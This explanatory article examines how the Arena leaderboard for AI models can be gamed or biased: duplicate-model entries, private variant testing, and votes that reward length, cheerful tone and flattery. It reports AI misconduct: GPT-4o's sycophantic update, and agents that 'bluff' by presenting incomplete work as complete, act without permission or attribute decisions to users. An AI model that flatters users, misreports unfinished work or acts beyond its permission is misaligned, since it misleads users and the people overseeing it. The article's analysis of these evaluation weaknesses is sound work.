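Suppose models A, B, C and D have each fought 100 battles against each of the others. A and B split their battles 50-50. A beat C 80 times and D 40 times, while B beat each of them 60 times. A and B therefore have 170 wins each, and because every pair has met equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives them the same score. If an exact copy of C then joins and fights 100 battles against each model, A gets another 80 wins and B gets only 60, so A moves ahead. The copy would make no difference on average if a single number fully described each model's strength, but real models do better against some opponents than a single number would predict.

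In simulations on 55 models, a target model rose by up to 15 places, from 19th to 4th, after the researchers added ten copies of whichever model helped it most. Gains of one to seven places were more typical. Combined with strategic prompting, the tactic raised one model by 45 places. The researchers did not try it on the live site, and they assumed that every copy would exactly repeat the original's past results, including any lucky ones.

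In tests, a defense that gives more weight to wins by models with strong head-to-head records cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8. But the average gain rose slightly, from 2.7 places to 2.8, so the defense mainly prevents extreme jumps.

Arena's entry rules may be a better obstacle. In April 2026, Arena accepted models that were generally available to the public. Under its later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it accepts only "first-party foundation models", which seems to rule out entering a copy of another company's model. A provider could still enter its own older or smaller models.

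### What Arena's rules now allow

Arena has adopted some of the changes Singh and colleagues asked for, but not the first one on this list, which they called the most urgent.

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Arena gives the results to the provider, which can withdraw a variant during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Providers can test several, with no stated limit except Arena's capacity |
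| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose models for battles more fairly | Public models usually have equal chances, but Arena can adjust them |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list, which began in June 2025 |

Up to 80% of battles could involve a private variant, since every battle must include at least one public model but only 20% must be between two public models. Arena also gives providers conversation data from these tests. LMArena's earlier policy limited the votes it shared to samples of up to 20%, but the current policy includes no such limit.

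Other rules make it harder to test one model and release another. A provider that wants a leaderboard score before the full public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Providers must also keep a launched model available for at least 30 days, and they cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

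The rule meant to limit the effect of luck now covers more models but is less precise. In 2025, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena now labels the score of any model it tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until the model has "enough" fresh votes. The policy does not define "enough" or make clear whether the earlier votes still count toward the score. If they do, the best-scoring of ten identical copies of a model, with 1,200 old votes and 2,000 fresh ones, would still score about 6 points too high on average, as much as the gap between fifth and tenth place in November 2026.

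## Do the votes reward flattery, length and formatting?

A provider that tests many variants on Arena, or trains on the site's prompts, will tend to produce a model with the traits voters favor. Critics say these are often the wrong traits. A vote can take a few seconds, and voters don't have to check facts or run code. They can see length, tidy formatting and a warm tone at a glance, but can easily miss a mistake several paragraphs into a response.

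Willison complained in 2025 that bulleted lists and answers of a very specific length tended to do better. He became suspicious because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used every day, ranked 20th. That same month it was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Usage is only a hint of quality, because it also depends on price, and one large customer can shift the figures. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and conclude that preference leaderboards measure "the persuasiveness of outputs to typical users on typical queries". They offer no new voting data, and the remark is part of a broader argument that human-level AI is impossible. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which raised a similar concern, came from a Cohere-led team with a commercial stake in the ranking.

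Research on human ratings in general gives the critics some support. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI judges rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Arena's voters may do better, because they write their own prompts and often know something about the subject. Arena's founders reported in 2024 that the site's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

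### How style control works

Arena's main answer to the charge is style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced. It counts four things in each answer: tokens (fragments of words, a measure of length), headings, list items and bold passages. For each one, it then compares the two answers:

difference = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing by the total means that 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. After rescaling the differences so that they are comparable, Arena adds them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

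P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − s))

Here a and b are still the models' strengths, and s is the total advantage that A gets from style. To find s, Arena multiplies each of the four differences by the size of that feature's effect and adds the results. It estimates the effects and the strengths together. It can separate them because the style of a model's answers varies. If a model wins more often when its answer is the longer one, Arena attributes the extra wins to length. The model's score then shows how it would do against opponents whose answers are similar in length and formatting to its own.

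| Feature | Effect, all four features included | Equivalent in Arena points | Effect, length left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

Each point value is the effect of a one-unit difference, which by the usual convention means one standard deviation, a fairly typical gap between two answers. A length difference of that size is worth more than the 34 points between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. If two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is longer by this amount wins about 56% of the time.

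Lists look much more valuable when the calculation ignores length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists seems to be a preference for length.

### Who gained and who lost

The adjustment left the leader in place and rearranged the models below it. The table shows some of the largest changes, along with the leader for comparison. Several models could share a rank.

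| Model | All prompts, before and after | Hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 → 11 | 11 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, the small, cheap versions of larger models, tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the unadjusted list but were well behind it after the adjustment. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed at sixth, and it gained only one place on hard prompts.

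Arena still uses style control. The *Chatbot Arena* page on the website LLM Reference lists the style-controlled text ranking of October 28, 2026 as the default view. Arena returned the search leaderboard to the ordinary formula in August 2025, when it noticed that style affected search answers differently. The prediction markets settle on the text ranking without style control, so traders are betting on the version in which long answers help most.

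### Tone and emoji

By 2025, models on Arena had become more effusive, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to cover this. A Google model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and LMArena added the tones and the number of emoji to the calculation. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles and negative ones in 78%.

Those percentages probably overstate the value of cheerfulness, because they don't account for which models were cheerful. If the strongest new models were also the most cheerful, they would have won many of those battles anyway. In the full calculation, which adjusts for each model's strength, a very positive tone had an effect of 0.029, about an eighth of the effect of length. Emoji had a very small negative effect.

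The calculation also can't fully separate tone from correctness. LMArena's example of a negative answer is a reply to a riddle that asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The model scolds the user for an unnecessary detail and then answers seven, but the right answer is one. A voter who rejected this reply may have disliked the tone, the wrong answer or both.

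With the new adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena promised to add the adjustment to every category soon, but Arena's changelog, which starts in July 2025, has no entry for it.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

The experimental Maverick is the best-known case of a model made for Arena's voters. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which put Maverick in second place. Meta said in its announcement that the score came from an experimental chat version, but it gave developers a different version to download.

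After users complained, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena added that Meta's reading of the rules was not what it expected of providers. It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers, and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd.

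The drop of 30 places shows how far apart two models with the same name can rank. It doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the two versions may have differed in other ways too. Arena said it was updating its policies to prevent such confusion, and its rules now require the tested and released models to match.

### Do voters reward flattery?

Sycophancy is a more serious charge than cheerfulness. A sycophantic model puts pleasing users ahead of accuracy or good advice, for example by praising a bad business plan or accepting a false claim. It can do this in a neutral tone, and a cheerful model can still correct its users.

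LMArena's tone labels are therefore a poor test of sycophancy, though they overlap with it. Its example of a very positive answer opens by calling the user's question "delightful". In its example of a very negative answer, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model replies, bluntly but correctly, that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and had almost no disadvantage in the full calculation, though they might be expected to do badly if voters generally punished contradiction. This is only weak evidence against the charge that votes reward flattery, because the very negative group also seems to include answers to users who had asked for insults (Arena's example is "Roast me").

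The clearest sign that user feedback can encourage flattery comes from outside Arena. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favor agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes in the update had together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

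ChatGPT's users rated single answers from a product they knew, whereas Arena's voters compare answers from two anonymous models. Seeing a candid answer next to a flattering one might expose the flattery, or it might make the candid answer look unfriendly. A direct test would show voters pairs of answers that differed only in whether the model went along with the user's mistake.

### When style is part of quality

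Arena's defenders can reply that presentation is part of what people want from an answer. A numbered list is easier to follow than a dense paragraph when someone is repairing a bicycle, and a patient tone may help a nervous beginner. When LMSYS introduced style control, it similarly said that people care about how a model says something as well as what it says. The site still offers the unadjusted ranking for people who want presentation to count.

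A more technical objection is that the adjustment may discount real quality. A model that writes out its reasoning on a math problem gives a longer answer and is more likely to get it right. Style control estimates the effect of length from how often longer answers win, so it may credit length for some votes that were won by accuracy. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, using the same example, and said it hoped to run randomized trials. Such trials could show the same answer to some voters with formatting and to others without it, to measure how much the formatting alone affects votes.

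Style control can also remove too little, because it adjusts for only four easily counted features. A provider can still gain votes with a confident tone, a compliment or an agreeable conclusion. Because the list of features is public, providers also know which ones no longer help.

### Harder questions and other measures

One way to make votes more informative is to count only those on demanding prompts. Arena's hard-prompt category covers about a third of all prompts. In November 2025, Arena added an expert category, which covers 5.5%, and eight occupational ones, including medicine and law. Arena selects expert prompts for their specificity and depth of reasoning, not for the voter's expertise. Someone who writes a specialized question is probably a better judge of the answers than a random visitor, but their vote still only records which answer they preferred. Style also affected votes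 on hard prompts. When Arena adjusted for style in 2024, GPT-4o mini fell seven places in the hard-prompt ranking and five in the overall ranking.

AutoEvals, which Arena's *Product Changelog* dates to July 2026, also measure only preference. They rank models with the help of reward models, AI systems that Arena built from its users' past choices to predict what people will like. Any bias in the votes is likely to carry over into these rankings.

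Arena's ranking of agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line, is a bigger departure. It assigns models to users' tasks at random and measures what happens next. When Arena launched it in June 2026, the score combined five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user praised the work more than they complained
- whether the model fixed its mistakes when the user corrected it
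- how quickly it recovered from errors on the command line
- whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist

The first three signals depend on the user's reactions, so a persuasive agent could still do better than it deserves. Arena itself found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". In November 2026 it dropped the signal for nonexistent tools, because the best models now rarely make that mistake. It also renamed the first signal "Task Completion", according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which reproduces Arena's announcements. The new name sounds more objective, but the signal still measures the user's approval or disapproval.

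The Alignment Index, which Arena launched in October 2026, goes furthest beyond measuring preference. It measures how often agents act without permission, claim to have finished work they haven't, or attribute decisions to users who never made them. Since a revision on November 17, AI judges from several laboratories have reviewed each sampled session in full, and Arena counts a failure only if most of them agree. If a user asks for slides covering all eight points in their notes and the agent presents slides covering only seven as complete, the judges should flag this even if the user is delighted. Releasebot reports that most models' failure rates rose under the new method, while the rankings stayed broadly the same.

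The index is limited because it relies on the judgment of AI models, which can also make mistakes, and looks for only three kinds of failure. Arena keeps the index separate from its main agent score. It also has no effect on the text leaderboard, where a factual error lowers a model's score only if it leads to fewer votes.

### Voters have become harder to please

Voters' standards can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models that had not changed during that time. Voters could choose a winner, call a tie or say that both answers were bad. For the same two models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, and the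 share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Harder prompts and changes to the site did not explain the trend. It also appeared among the same voters over time, although the researchers could identify voters only by IP address. People may have come to expect more as models improved or started reading more carefully, but we can't tell which from the votes.

Voters' preferences between models were much steadier. Throughout 2024, when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no clear trend. This is reassuring for the ranking, which depends on comparisons between models.

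It is less reassuring for anyone comparing scores from different years. Chen and colleagues treat a "both are bad" vote as a tie in their own ratings. If Arena does the same, pickier voters will shrink the gaps between models. Suppose voters pick a winner in 64% of battles and choose the stronger model in two-thirds of those. Counting the rest as ties puts the stronger model 75 points ahead. If voters pick a winner only half the time, with the same preference, the lead falls to 58 points. With no ties, it would be 120. Since 2026, Arena has added battles from ordinary chats, which count only when the user picks a winner. This could widen the gaps again.

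A higher score also does not mean that users are more satisfied. The average strength of the models in Arena's battles rose by 245 points over the study period, so a typical model from the end would win about 78% of battles against one from the start. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of battles in the final month, up from 19.4% in the first.
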